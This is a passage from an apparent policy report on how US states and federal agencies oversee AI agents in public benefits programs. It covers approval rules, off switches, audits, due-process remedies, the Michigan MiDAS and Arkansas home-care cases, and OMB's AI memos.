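Some state security officials worry about unannounced changes. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* surveyed the chief information security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, and found that 84 percent help review proposed uses of generative AI. But one complained about vendors "auto-enabling AI features" in products that agencies already use, and another described vendors adding AI before the state could assess the risks. A nightly test might catch those features, which a review at the time of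 purchase can't.

The same survey suggests that many states will struggle to do more monitoring. Only 22 percent of the officials were very or extremely confident that their state's information was protected from cyberthreats, down from 48 percent in 2022, and 16 percent reported budget cuts. Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, found in its *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) that very few states have fully built AI into their core operations with robust measurement.

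Complaints are another way to find errors. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026) sets a good standard: a person will see each report of a problem, and repeated problems will lead to changes in the system. But complaints reveal only the errors people notice, and the cook never saw the income figure the agent had recorded.

### Stopping an agent

Texas requires that people be able to disable a harmful system. Oregon has agencies state on a form whether they can turn an AI system off. An off switch is not much use unless the agency has also decided who can pause the system and what will happen to the work when it stops. Oregon's risk framework suggests that agencies make these decisions but does not require them to.

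A caseworker might notice at 4 p.m. on a Friday that the agent is closing files it should leave open. If only a manager in another department can stop it, and nobody reaches that manager until 8 a.m. on Monday, an agent that closes 20 files an hour will close another 1,280. Letting any caseworker pause closures would lead to some false alarms, but each would only delay closures briefly.

Canceling an agent's credentials is usually the surest way to stop it, because it then loses access to the case system even if it never processes an instruction to stop. The program can also remove access in steps, first taking away the agent's power to close files and send letters while still letting it read documents and fill in forms.

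Canceling an agent's access doesn't reverse what it has already done. Letters may already be in the mail, and some files will be half finished. The program needs logs to find every file the agent touched since the fault began, and enough trained employees to process applications by hand. If the program cut those jobs when it adopted the agent, its managers may keep a faulty agent running in January because they have no other way to get the work done. A practice day each fall with the agent turned off would show whether the program can still operate without it.

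### The cost of approval

The main argument against heavy approval rules is that they use up the time an agent saves. In the invented example, reviewing all 2,000 actions takes 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 full-time employees. NASCIO sees agents as a way to clear backlogs while many state employees retire, but agents can't do that if every action waits for a person. Applicants wait longer too. If each request for a missing document sits in an approval queue for three days, families go three more days without heating money. Employees who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them, and then approve a wrongful denial without reading it.

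This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but it doesn't justify letting an agent close files alone, because a wrongful closure can leave a family without heat for the winter. A request for an unnecessary document wastes some of the applicant's time. In the example, reviewing only the risky actions took ten hours a day, a tenth of the time needed to review them all.

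Agencies also have a reason to review too little. The program pays for the reviewers, but applicants bear most of the harm from errors that nobody catches, and that harm doesn't appear in the program's budget. The state therefore has good reason to set a minimum, such as requiring reviewers to approve every denial and closure, and leave the rest to the agency.

The minimum doesn't have to be permanent. NASCIO expects states to give agents more autonomy in internal work before using them in services to citizens, and it recommends a slow, incremental approach. The heating program could start by having caseworkers approve every closure and record how often they overrule the agent. If they overruled it no more than once or twice in 600 closures, the program might reasonably ask the state for permission to check a sample instead. If the vendor then changed the model, caseworkers should go back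 to approving every closure, because the 600 files were evidence about the old model.

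## Who answers when an agent breaks a rule or harms someone?

Suppose the vendor replaces the heating program's model. The state has told the manager to go back to having a person approve every closure, but she is busy and keeps checking only a sample. The state's AI officer might notice and order her to stop, or an auditor might notice a year later. A family whose application the agent closed might appeal or sue. The agency is legally responsible for what its agent does, because software can't hold public office or owe anyone money. It is much less certain that anyone will find the mistake, prove it and make the agency correct it.

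### What a state's AI officer can enforce

Fox-Sowell, citing NASCIO's count, reports that at least 46 states have put someone in charge of AI and that 25 have an official with AI in their title. In 2023, fewer than one state in five had a chief AI officer or similar post. In NASCIO's November 2026 survey of these officials, 76 percent were the first to hold the job as their state now defines it, so most have no predecessor's example to follow when an agency ignores them.

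The survey covered 33 states and territories, but Fox-Sowell's article doesn't list them. At least 13 of the 46 states with an AI lead did not take part. Their AI offices may be weaker than those of the states that did, since an official with no staff has less time for surveys.

Forty-four percent of officers could set statewide AI policy alone, and another 16 percent shared that power. If 32 people answered these questions, which would fit the percentages, 14 could set policy alone, five shared the power and 13 could not set policy at all. Just over half could enforce compliance. An officer who cannot enforce compliance can tell the heating program's manager that she has broken the policy, but must then persuade the CIO or the governor's office to act.

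Even officers who have the power may lack the money to use it, since more than half of the states in the survey had no dedicated AI budget. In the earlier example, rechecking 300 refusals took caseworkers 100 hours and cost $5,000. An officer with no budget would have to ask the heating program to pay for the investigation into its own refusals.

State privacy officers can't easily fill the gap. NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026) counts 31 states with a chief privacy officer or equivalent. Many of these officers are central to AI governance, but most still lack dedicated funding, clear authority and enough staff. A state could have two offices monitoring the same agent without either being able to switch it off.

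NASCIO recommends giving chief AI officers full authority to set and enforce standards. NASCIO isn't neutral, since it represents the CIOs to whom many of these officers report. The recommendation seems right but incomplete, because the same office often promotes, approves and checks AI. If the CIO's office approved the heating program's agent in October, it has a reason to avoid finding in February that the approval was a mistake.

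### What outside auditors have found

Auditors don't have that conflict of interest. New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, is elected separately from the governor. In April 2025, he published an audit of the state's AI policy and of AI use at the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. According to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025), the uses included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent applications, though none was presented as an agent.

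The comptroller concluded that central guidance and oversight were inadequate and that the state had no inventory of its AI. The state's policy was eight pages long, with two sentences on bias, and employees had received little training, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The page count is weak evidence of poor governance, since a one-page policy requiring a person to read every denial would protect the cook better than 50 pages of principles. The thin treatment of bias is more serious, because an agency that wanted to test a system for bias would have found little help in the policy.

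The audit made seven recommendations (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads*, 2025), but the comptroller could not order anyone to carry them out. New York had just hired its first chief AI officer, who was left to address most of the problem. In an op-ed the next month, summarized by the legal blog NYPPL in *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Comptroller DiNapoli argued that outside audits would still be necessary if a law required agencies to disclose their AI. California's experience supports that view, since its agencies reported no high-risk systems one year and six the next.

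An auditor can also return to check whether its recommendations were followed. DiNapoli's office audited New York City's AI governance in 2023 and made three recommendations. More than two years later, the city's technology office had "partially implemented" all of them, according to Smart Cities Dive. It still hadn't finished its requirements for approving AI tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias. Without the follow-up, the city could have reported progress and done nothing more.

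Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which works for the legislature, has followed the state's mandatory approval process more closely. JLARC's *VITA Update* (2025) found that the state's IT agency, VITA, had approved more than 90 uses of AI and that many more were waiting for review or approval. The registry of those uses was out of date and incomplete. VITA acknowledged that its guidance, support and coordination needed to keep evolving. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reported that agencies required to use the registry were increasingly frustrated with it.

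A year later, JLARC reported that the state was still "falling short". The rules were unclear and agencies had no guidance on assessing risk, according to *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026). The commission wanted risk-based criteria and timely updates (Palmer, 2026, *JLARC report*). This fits the backlog, since a state that requires approval for every AI capability without sorting them by risk can leave a benefits agent waiting in the same line as a tool that tidies meeting notes.

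The commission suggested using AI to reduce errors in food assistance, according to *JLARC* (Scott, 2026). It also called for more expertise in government. Several legislators from Southwest Virginia told Dickens that they expected action in the 2027 session (*Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*, 2026).

Virginia has a form that seems to be part of the answer. Agencies are to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, from the state's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, before they buy AI that processes personal information, before they deploy AI that will "make or inform" decisions about people, and when they significantly modify a system. High-risk systems need a new assessment every year. The word "inform" would cover the tool that filled in the cook's income, which Texas exempts. The form is undated, so it may be newer than JLARC's research.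 Or agencies may have had the form but no guidance on how to judge the risks they wrote down.

The published accounts of both states' audits cover policies, approvals and registries. To find out whether an agent was harming people, an auditor would also need to examine cases, for example by comparing 300 randomly chosen closed heating applications with their original documents. State auditors already test samples of benefit cases for improper payments. If they also sampled refusals and closures, they would find errors that cost applicants money as well as those that cost the state.

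### Notice, hearings and the state's immunity

The cook can seek a hearing without waiting for an auditor. The due process clauses of the federal and state constitutions require government to give people notice and a fair hearing when it takes their property, and courts count some public benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before New York City could cut off someone's welfare payments.

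Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and how much extra safeguards would likely reduce it, and the cost to the government. This test suits agents well because an agency can measure some of these factors. If the heating program's own tests showed that its agent misread vacation payouts, and a three-minute check would have caught the mistake, a court would have good reason to require the check.

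The cook first has to show that she had a property interest in the benefit. A person has one only if the law entitles her to the benefit, and a program with limited money may not create that entitlement. A family already receiving a grant has a stronger claim than a new applicant, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants have a property interest.

A statute can entitle her to a hearing anyway. If the program uses money from the federal Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, the state must offer a fair administrative hearing to anyone whose claim it denies or does not act on "with reasonable promptness". So if an agent leaves an application at the back of a queue until February, the applicant can ask for a hearing about the delay, even though the state has not denied the claim.

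An administrative appeal is usually the cheapest remedy. The cook requests a hearing by a deadline, often without a lawyer. An official who did not make the original decision reviews her documents and can order the agency to pay. If that official saw the pay stub, they would probably notice the $900 payout. But the order would correct only her case. The other 29 families whose income the agent misread would each have to appeal too, and none of them would know about her appeal.

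Suing for money is harder because of sovereign immunity, the rule that people can't sue a state for damages unless it has agreed to let them. Most states allow suits for some kinds of harm, typically with exceptions and caps on damages. Federal courts can order state officials to stop an ongoing violation of the Constitution, but the main federal civil rights statute does not allow damages against the state itself. So a court could order the heating program to send proper notices next winter without compensating anyone harmed this winter.

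### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The main American precedent for automated decisions on this scale is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in 2013. MiDAS followed rules that people had written in advance and was not an AI agent. Oregon's AI policy excludes such systems, so it probably wouldn't cover MiDAS today.

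MiDAS compared what people reported when they claimed benefits with what their employers reported paying them. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, or gave an answer that the rules treated as suspicious, the system could determine that the claimant had committed fraud without an employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

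Some of the disagreements arose because the system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including those when she claimed benefits.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that MiDAS had decided 40,195 of the cases by itself, and that 85 percent of those findings were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 automated findings had put the error rate at 93 percent, which people still quote more often.

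Employees had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong too. Altogether, the state wrongly accused people in about 44,000 of 62,784 cases. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure exactly what the employees contributed. But nearly half the fraud findings were wrong even when employees took part, which is a serious warning for any state whose policy requires only "appropriate" review.

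Grant Bauserman, one of the people affected, collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearing office sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It reviewed his documents only after that, and in September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

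Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the accusation because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he stopped checking after his benefits ended. The cook's agent made a similar mistake when it wrote to her old address and treated her failure to reply as an answer.

Bauserman sued in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case moved between Michigan's courts for seven years, partly over whether the claimants had filed in time. One named plaintiff lost his claim because he had missed a six-month deadline. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution.

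Justice Megan Cavanagh reasoned for the majority that a state must be held responsible for the damage when it breaks its own constitution, as AP's *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022) reported. Under the court's two exceptions, claimants can't get damages if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Michigan's unemployment law provided appeals, but the majority held that these were for challenging decisions about benefits, not the taking of someone's property without due process.

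The case had not gone to trial, so the court had to accept the claimants' allegations as true. It decided only that they could seek damages if they proved those allegations. Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and that the majority's test did not let legislators know which remedies the court would find adequate. His second objection has some force for a state that wants to design its appeals before it buys an agent.

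Justice Elizabeth Welch, who joined most of the majority opinion, expected such claims to be rare because an adequate remedy already exists in most cases. She wrote that a remedy could be a refund or just more process, and that it didn't have to cover the person's full loss. On that view, a heating program with prompt hearings and back payments might owe the cook her grant but nothing for the weeks she was cold. The state would still have a useful incentive to provide good appeals, because they would protect it from damages.

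In October 2022 Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) had put the number of workers who could sue at about 40,000, but the six-month deadline must have excluded many of them. The state also changed its unemployment law to forbid a finding of fraud based solely on a discrepancy that a computer identified. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently. This requirement is close to the fixed rule that most AI policies lack, and it applies whether the computer runs a formula or an agent.

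Other states' courts may not follow Michigan, where immunity is no defense to claims under the state constitution, according to Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. The Michigan justices cited a count in which state courts were "nearly equally divided" on allowing damages. That count came from a 2017 Iowa decision, which Iowa's supreme court overruled in 2023. Federal courts have also become less willing to allow damages. Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts the Michigan ruling with a US Supreme Court decision from the same year that all but ended new damages claims brought directly under the federal Constitution.

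### Arkansas's formula for home care

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with a formula for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people would get through a Medicaid program. The formula cut weekly care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours to 32. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the nurse who assessed Dobbs couldn't explain the cut. The formula was another older automated system that couldn't plan or act.

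Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the system in federal and state court. While preparing for a hearing, people who worked on the system found that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The error had affected hundreds of people, most of whom had received too few hours. None of them could have found the error from the notices the state sent them. A federal judge had already ruled that these notices did not explain the cuts well enough.

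The claimants won in state court on a different point. In 2018 a judge blocked the formula because the department had adopted it without giving the public the notice that Arkansas law requires for new rules. The judge didn't have to decide whether the formula was accurate.

That argument could apply to an agent. Suppose the heating program instructs its agent to "count every payment shown on the pay stub". That instruction changes who qualifies, so it is arguably a rule, and the program should have asked for public comment before using it. The argument is weaker if nobody wrote such an instruction and the model tends to count vacation payouts anyway, because that tendency shows up only in the model's results, while lawyers in Arkansas had a formula they could examine.

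### Records the cook would need

Bauserman had proof of his innocence but could not get anyone to look at it in time. The cook might not even know what had gone wrong, and these records would help her find out.

| Record | What it could show her | What might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Denial or closure notice | The $3,400 figure and the rule the agency applied | It may say only "over income" or "no response" |
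| Her documents, with dates | That the pay stub listed a $900 payout, and when her second one arrived | Nobody matched the second one to her file |
| Log of the agent's actions | When it entered the income, moved the file and closed it | The agency may not treat the log as part of her file |
| Model version and instructions on that day | Whether a recent change caused the error | The vendor may claim a trade secret |
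| Record of human review | Who approved the closure, and what they had open at the time | An approval may show only that someone clicked |
| Test results and impact assessment | Whether the program already knew about the problem | Texas keeps its assessments confidential |

Existing law gives her some of this. In Medicaid appeals, for example, federal rules let people examine their case file and the documents the state will use at the hearing. A heating program may have similar rules. But an agency could store the agent's log in a separate system, call it technical data and leave it out of the file. A sentence in the state's AI policy could prevent that by making the log part of the case file whenever an agent works on an application.

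Virginia's assessment form refers to the state's Government Data Collection and Dissemination Practices Act. The law, which long predates modern AI, generally lets people inspect the personal information an agency holds about them and ask for corrections. A recorded income of $3,400 is personal information, whether a person or an AI agent entered it. A cook in Virginia might therefore find the error by requesting the record, without mentioning AI.

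She would still have to appeal in time, and having 30 days to do so helps her little if the agency takes 45 days to send the log. The fairest solution is to start the 30 days when she receives a notice that shows the income the agency used.

Bauserman's appeal also did not stop the agency from taking his refund six months later. When an agency uses an agent, it can easily prevent this by having the case system block the agent from closing, collecting or sending demands on any file with an open appeal. Because an agent can work much faster than a hearing office, without such a block it may take several more steps against someone before an official reads her appeal.

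### Who decided, and who pays

The legal decision-maker is the agency, or whichever official the statute names. Software has no legal standing of its own, and using it to make decisions did not shield the state in any of these cases. In Arkansas, the department was still responsible for an outside company's programming error. The Michigan court held that the state can be responsible for what its "agents" do, whether or not they were following official policy, but it meant people acting on the state's behalf, not AI agents.

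The case would be harder if a statute said that "the director shall determine" who gets a grant. Directors can usually delegate such work to employees, but an applicant could argue that software is different because it can't exercise the judgment the legislature asked for. A real review by a caseworker would answer most of that argument, but a batch approval of 200 closures might not.

The individual caseworker is a poor choice to hold responsible, because she may have had only a minute per file and no access to the pay stub. If the program set up the review that way, whoever designed or approved it is more responsible than she is. Agencies should record that person's name or office before launch, so that they can't later blame whoever is most junior.

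The vendor pays mainly if its contract with the state requires it to. The cook has no contract with the vendor, so she could sue it for negligence, but courts often restrict such claims when the only loss is money, and the vendor could argue that it built what the state ordered. If the state pays her, it can try to recover the money under the contract's liability terms. A vendor is most likely to be held liable when it failed to meet a measured error rate it had promised, or changed the model without telling the agency.

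In many cases no lawyer will take the claim. If thirty families each lost a $500 grant, a lawyer who kept a third of the $15,000 total would earn $5,000 for a dispute that could last as long as Bauserman's. Legal aid offices can take such cases without a fee, as in Arkansas, but they have few lawyers and many clients. For an error of this size, a good appeal process and an auditor would help the families far more than a right to sue.

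### Is existing law enough?

The case for relying on existing law is fairly strong. Due process applies to what the government does, whatever tools it uses. Courts in Michigan and Arkansas dealt with harmful automation without an AI statute. A new law could easily be narrower than the old principles, as the exemptions in Texas and Kentucky show. An agency that refuses someone a benefit must be able to explain why. If it can't because an AI agent made the decision, it should lose the appeal, and after a few losses it would probably keep better records.

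That reasoning works when there is a decision to appeal, but agents can cause harm before a decision or without one. When the agency's chatbot discouraged the cook from applying, she had nothing to appeal, and a court would struggle to identify what the state had taken from her.

It is also difficult to prove what an agent did. A lawyer can rerun a fixed formula and get the same answer, but an agent may take different steps with the same file, and the vendor may have retired the model by the time of the hearing. A log made at the time may be the only reliable evidence. If the program kept no log, the law usually lets the hearing officer decide from the original documents, which would correct the cook's income but wouldn't show whether the agent had misread anyone else's.

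Appeals also can't correct errors as fast as a faulty agent could make them if each person has to find the error in her own case. Michigan wrongly accused people in tens of thousands of cases in under two years, and the courts took seven years to settle the claims. A state that put a faulty agent into several programs could do similar damage in a few months.

So existing law seems adequate for deciding who is responsible, but not for providing evidence or finding the other victims. States could fill most of the gap by requiring agencies to keep the agent's log for as long as anyone can appeal, print the key facts on every notice, and, when an appeal reveals an error that may have affected others, search for those cases and reopen them. These duties have little to do with how AI works. In Michigan, the last one would have helped the most people, because each successful protest was a sign that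 other findings were wrong.

An executive order is a weak way to create such duties. California's Executive Order N-9-26 ends with a clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable against the state, its agencies or its employees, and the governor's earlier order on AI purchasing, N-5-26, has a similar clause. Such clauses are routine and let a governor direct agencies without exposing the state to lawsuits over missed deadlines. They don't take away rights that people already have under a statute or the constitution. But if a California order with that clause required agencies to reopen wrongly closed cases, only the governor could make them do it.

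As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on harm caused by a state agency's AI agent. The lack of rulings isn't evidence that agents have harmed no one. Few states run agents in production, administrative hearings rarely produce published opinions, and someone who never receives heating assistance may not know that an agent closed their application.

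## How do federal rules compare?

Federal agencies must test their riskiest AI before using it, let people appeal its results, and stop using systems that break the rules. These requirements don't cover state agencies, but the federal government pays for much of what state benefits offices do, so it can set conditions on how they decide cases. The White House has also tried to limit the AI laws that states pass.

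### Three memos

The federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its director, Russell Vought, has signed three memos on the AI that agencies buy or use.

The most important federal rule is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply seven minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. If a system doesn't comply, the agency has to stop using it.

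The federal impact assessment is stricter than most state versions. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. If the heating program had followed this rule, the cook's lawyer could have found out who approved the agent.

The memo classifies AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. It doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers fully and partly autonomous systems, and actions as well as decisions. It excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably wouldn't have covered Michigan's fraud system. Unlike Oregon's policy, it covers systems that use only machine learning.

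Suppose a federal agency ran the heating program. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding who gets critical benefits. The agent's $3,400 entry was the only reason the cook was refused, so the agent should count as high-impact, although Texas would exempt it as preparatory. But a federal official could exclude it by determining in writing that the caseworker's own judgment was the principal basis. The tool that put the cook's file at the back of the queue would be even easier to exclude.

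The memo describes risk more broadly than this test does. It says AI can cause harm when it only informs a decision, or when it "silently declines to take an action", as with the pay stub that nobody matched to the cook's file. But the seven practices apply only if the AI was a principal basis for what happened.

Agencies can also avoid some of the practices through pilots and waivers. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. Most of the state projects described earlier are pilots or proposals, so a state that copied this exemption would exempt many of its first agents. Even a small pilot can leave 50 families without heat if it closes their applications. For other uses, the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create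 an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

The second memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchasing. It directs agencies to test AI before choosing a vendor, to the greatest extent practicable. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use their own data, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. This resembles the test the heating program could run on past applications, including the cases it keeps secret.

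Contracts must also let the agency keep testing after the purchase and must bar vendors from training commercial models on its nonpublic data without consent. Rules on updates are weaker. Agencies should only "consider" requiring notice of new AI features, and the memo encourages them to have vendors restore an old version if a new one performs badly.

The purchasing memo applies to existing contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them, which would help a program that signed a long contract before agents existed. But it excludes common commercial products with AI inside, such as an ordinary word processor, so it might not cover an agent added in an office software update. It also describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, while the risk memo uses the phrase "a principal basis". Because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, two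 officials could classify the same agent differently.

In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04; Vought, 2025) added conditions for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, acknowledge uncertainty, and avoid favoring "ideological dogmas". The memo also covers models inside other products.

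Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users and a way to report problems. Those documents describe the model in general and don't cover how well it reads pay stubs. The contract should let the agency cancel if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The memo offers no remedy as strong for an agent that miscounts income.

All three memos appear to be in force as of early December 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) cited them as current in a May purchasing letter. The third expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

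### What agencies reported

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that the latest inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous total. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at 70%. The two articles probably use different totals for 2024, since that year's inventory first listed about 1,750 uses and later about 2,130.

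Neither figure is a good measure of growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 mostly because it began reporting research projects, and many of the uses across government were still pilots or in development.

GovExec (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She considers the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, argued that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

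Friedler's test would clearly cover the cook's income figure. Like other broad triggers, it would also cover harmless tools, so agencies would need lighter duties for those.

The April 2026 deadline had some effect. The VA filled in the new risk fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and moved four others back to development or retired them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The article also reported that several large departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had not posted updated inventories.

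Other agencies changed the label instead. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Copilot Studio, as not high-impact. The new label may be correct for whatever agents the laboratory's employees had built with Copilot Studio by April, but a single label can't cover everything they might build later.

Agencies almost never used waivers. The only example in FedScoop's account was the Energy Department's waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An agency must justify and publish a waiver, so it has little reason to request one if it can decide that the use isn't high-impact. It must document that decision too, but the decision exempts the use from all seven practices.

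OMB's memo presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Outside auditors have found weaknesses in both the inventories and the risk controls. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information about each of their AI uses. In January 2026, the VA's inspector general warned that the department's health system had no formal way to track risks to patients from its generative AI chat tools. Inspections are needed to check whether an agency's monitoring process works, because a completed form can show only that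 the process exists.

### Federal guidance on agents

Neither OMB nor the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, appears to have issued binding rules specific to agents. On the inventory form described in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies describe a system's outputs and, for high-impact uses, report whether it has a fail-safe and an appeal process. The form has no field for what the system can change or when it last gained a new permission.

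Federal agencies can also report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including sorting email, prioritizing help-desk tickets and booking travel. One inventory entry could therefore cover every office that uses an agent to book travel, even though that agent can spend public money. OMB allows less secrecy than California does for its generative AI inventory. Federal agencies may withhold an entry only for a legal or policy reason, not to avoid embarrassment.

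Advice about agents comes mostly from security agencies. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on adopting agents, written with the National Security Agency and counterparts in four other countries. In the text published by the Australian co-author, ASD's ACSC, the agencies suggest considering whether to drop a low-value process before giving it to an agent. If the heating program rarely needs a second pay stub, it could stop asking for one. The cook's application would then have stayed open, and no agent would have had to chase her for a document.

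In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent acts without authorization. It is mainly for companies that train or test advanced agents, though it may also help organizations that use them. Its definition of an incident, like Utah's phrase "rogue AI agents", wouldn't cover a misread pay stub.

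NIST is also working on how to identify agents and control their access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on this subject. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Without one, a department that receives a request for wage records may struggle to tell which agent sent it and who is responsible.

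Federal advice on records fits agents poorly. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising documents. None involves an agent taking an action. Whether AI material is a federal record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it to make a decision, and agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have the next version. An agency could mistakenly treat an agent's note of "income $3,400" as intermediary and destroy it once it has a denial letter, although the note may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

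Federal officials also disagree about human review. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts. He would let agents work without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had strong risk management and monitored its networks. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favored keeping people involved.

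Rojas's conditions suit security work better than benefits, where an agent with narrow permissions can still enter the wrong income.

### One baseline or fifty

The table compares the federal rules for high-impact AI with some of the strongest state rules described earlier.

| Test | Federal rule | Strong state rule | Better for the cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Human oversight suited to the use, and a fail-safe when practicable | Montana: a person who can reject it reviews any AI recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights | Montana's, if the review comes before her file closes |
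| Testing | Tests before launch, monitoring afterward, and evaluation on data hidden from the vendor | Texas: documented performance before launch and after material changes | The federal rule |
| Accountability | An official signs for the risk, the agency stops AI that doesn't comply, and people can appeal when appropriate | Kentucky: disclosure of how the agency used AI, and an appeal. Maryland: policies for notifying people whom AI may have harmed | The state rules, because she would learn that something went wrong |

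The main advantage of a single baseline is that outsiders can compare agencies. Every federal agency had to answer the same questions by the same deadline, so a reporter could find the agencies that had fallen behind within days. Nobody can compare the states this way, because a system that one state calls "high-risk" may not meet another state's definition of the term.

But a weak phrase in a single baseline weakens every agency's rules. "Principal basis" lets all of them exclude AI whose output is a lesser basis for a decision, while Maryland can cover AI whose output is merely "a basis." A baseline can also be hard on small agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the pace of adoption varies greatly between agencies, and Wirtschafter suggested that differences in resources may be one reason.

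Federal rules aren't necessarily more durable either. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo that was about a year old. It kept many of the same practices, but the next OMB director could drop them. The inventory requirement is safer because Congress wrote it into law. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a federal agent couldn't sue solely because the agency skipped a test.

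A state could reasonably combine the federal testing rules, which are already written and tried, with Maryland's broader criteria for when the rules apply and Oregon's definition of an agent.

### Programs with federal money

Federal rules have a more direct effect on state AI agents in benefit programs. The strictest apply to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. Federal law requires the state employees who certify applicants to belong to a merit system, meaning the state hires and promotes them for their qualifications. Only these employees may interview applicants and decide whether they qualify. Others may help with prescreening, filling in forms and gathering documents.

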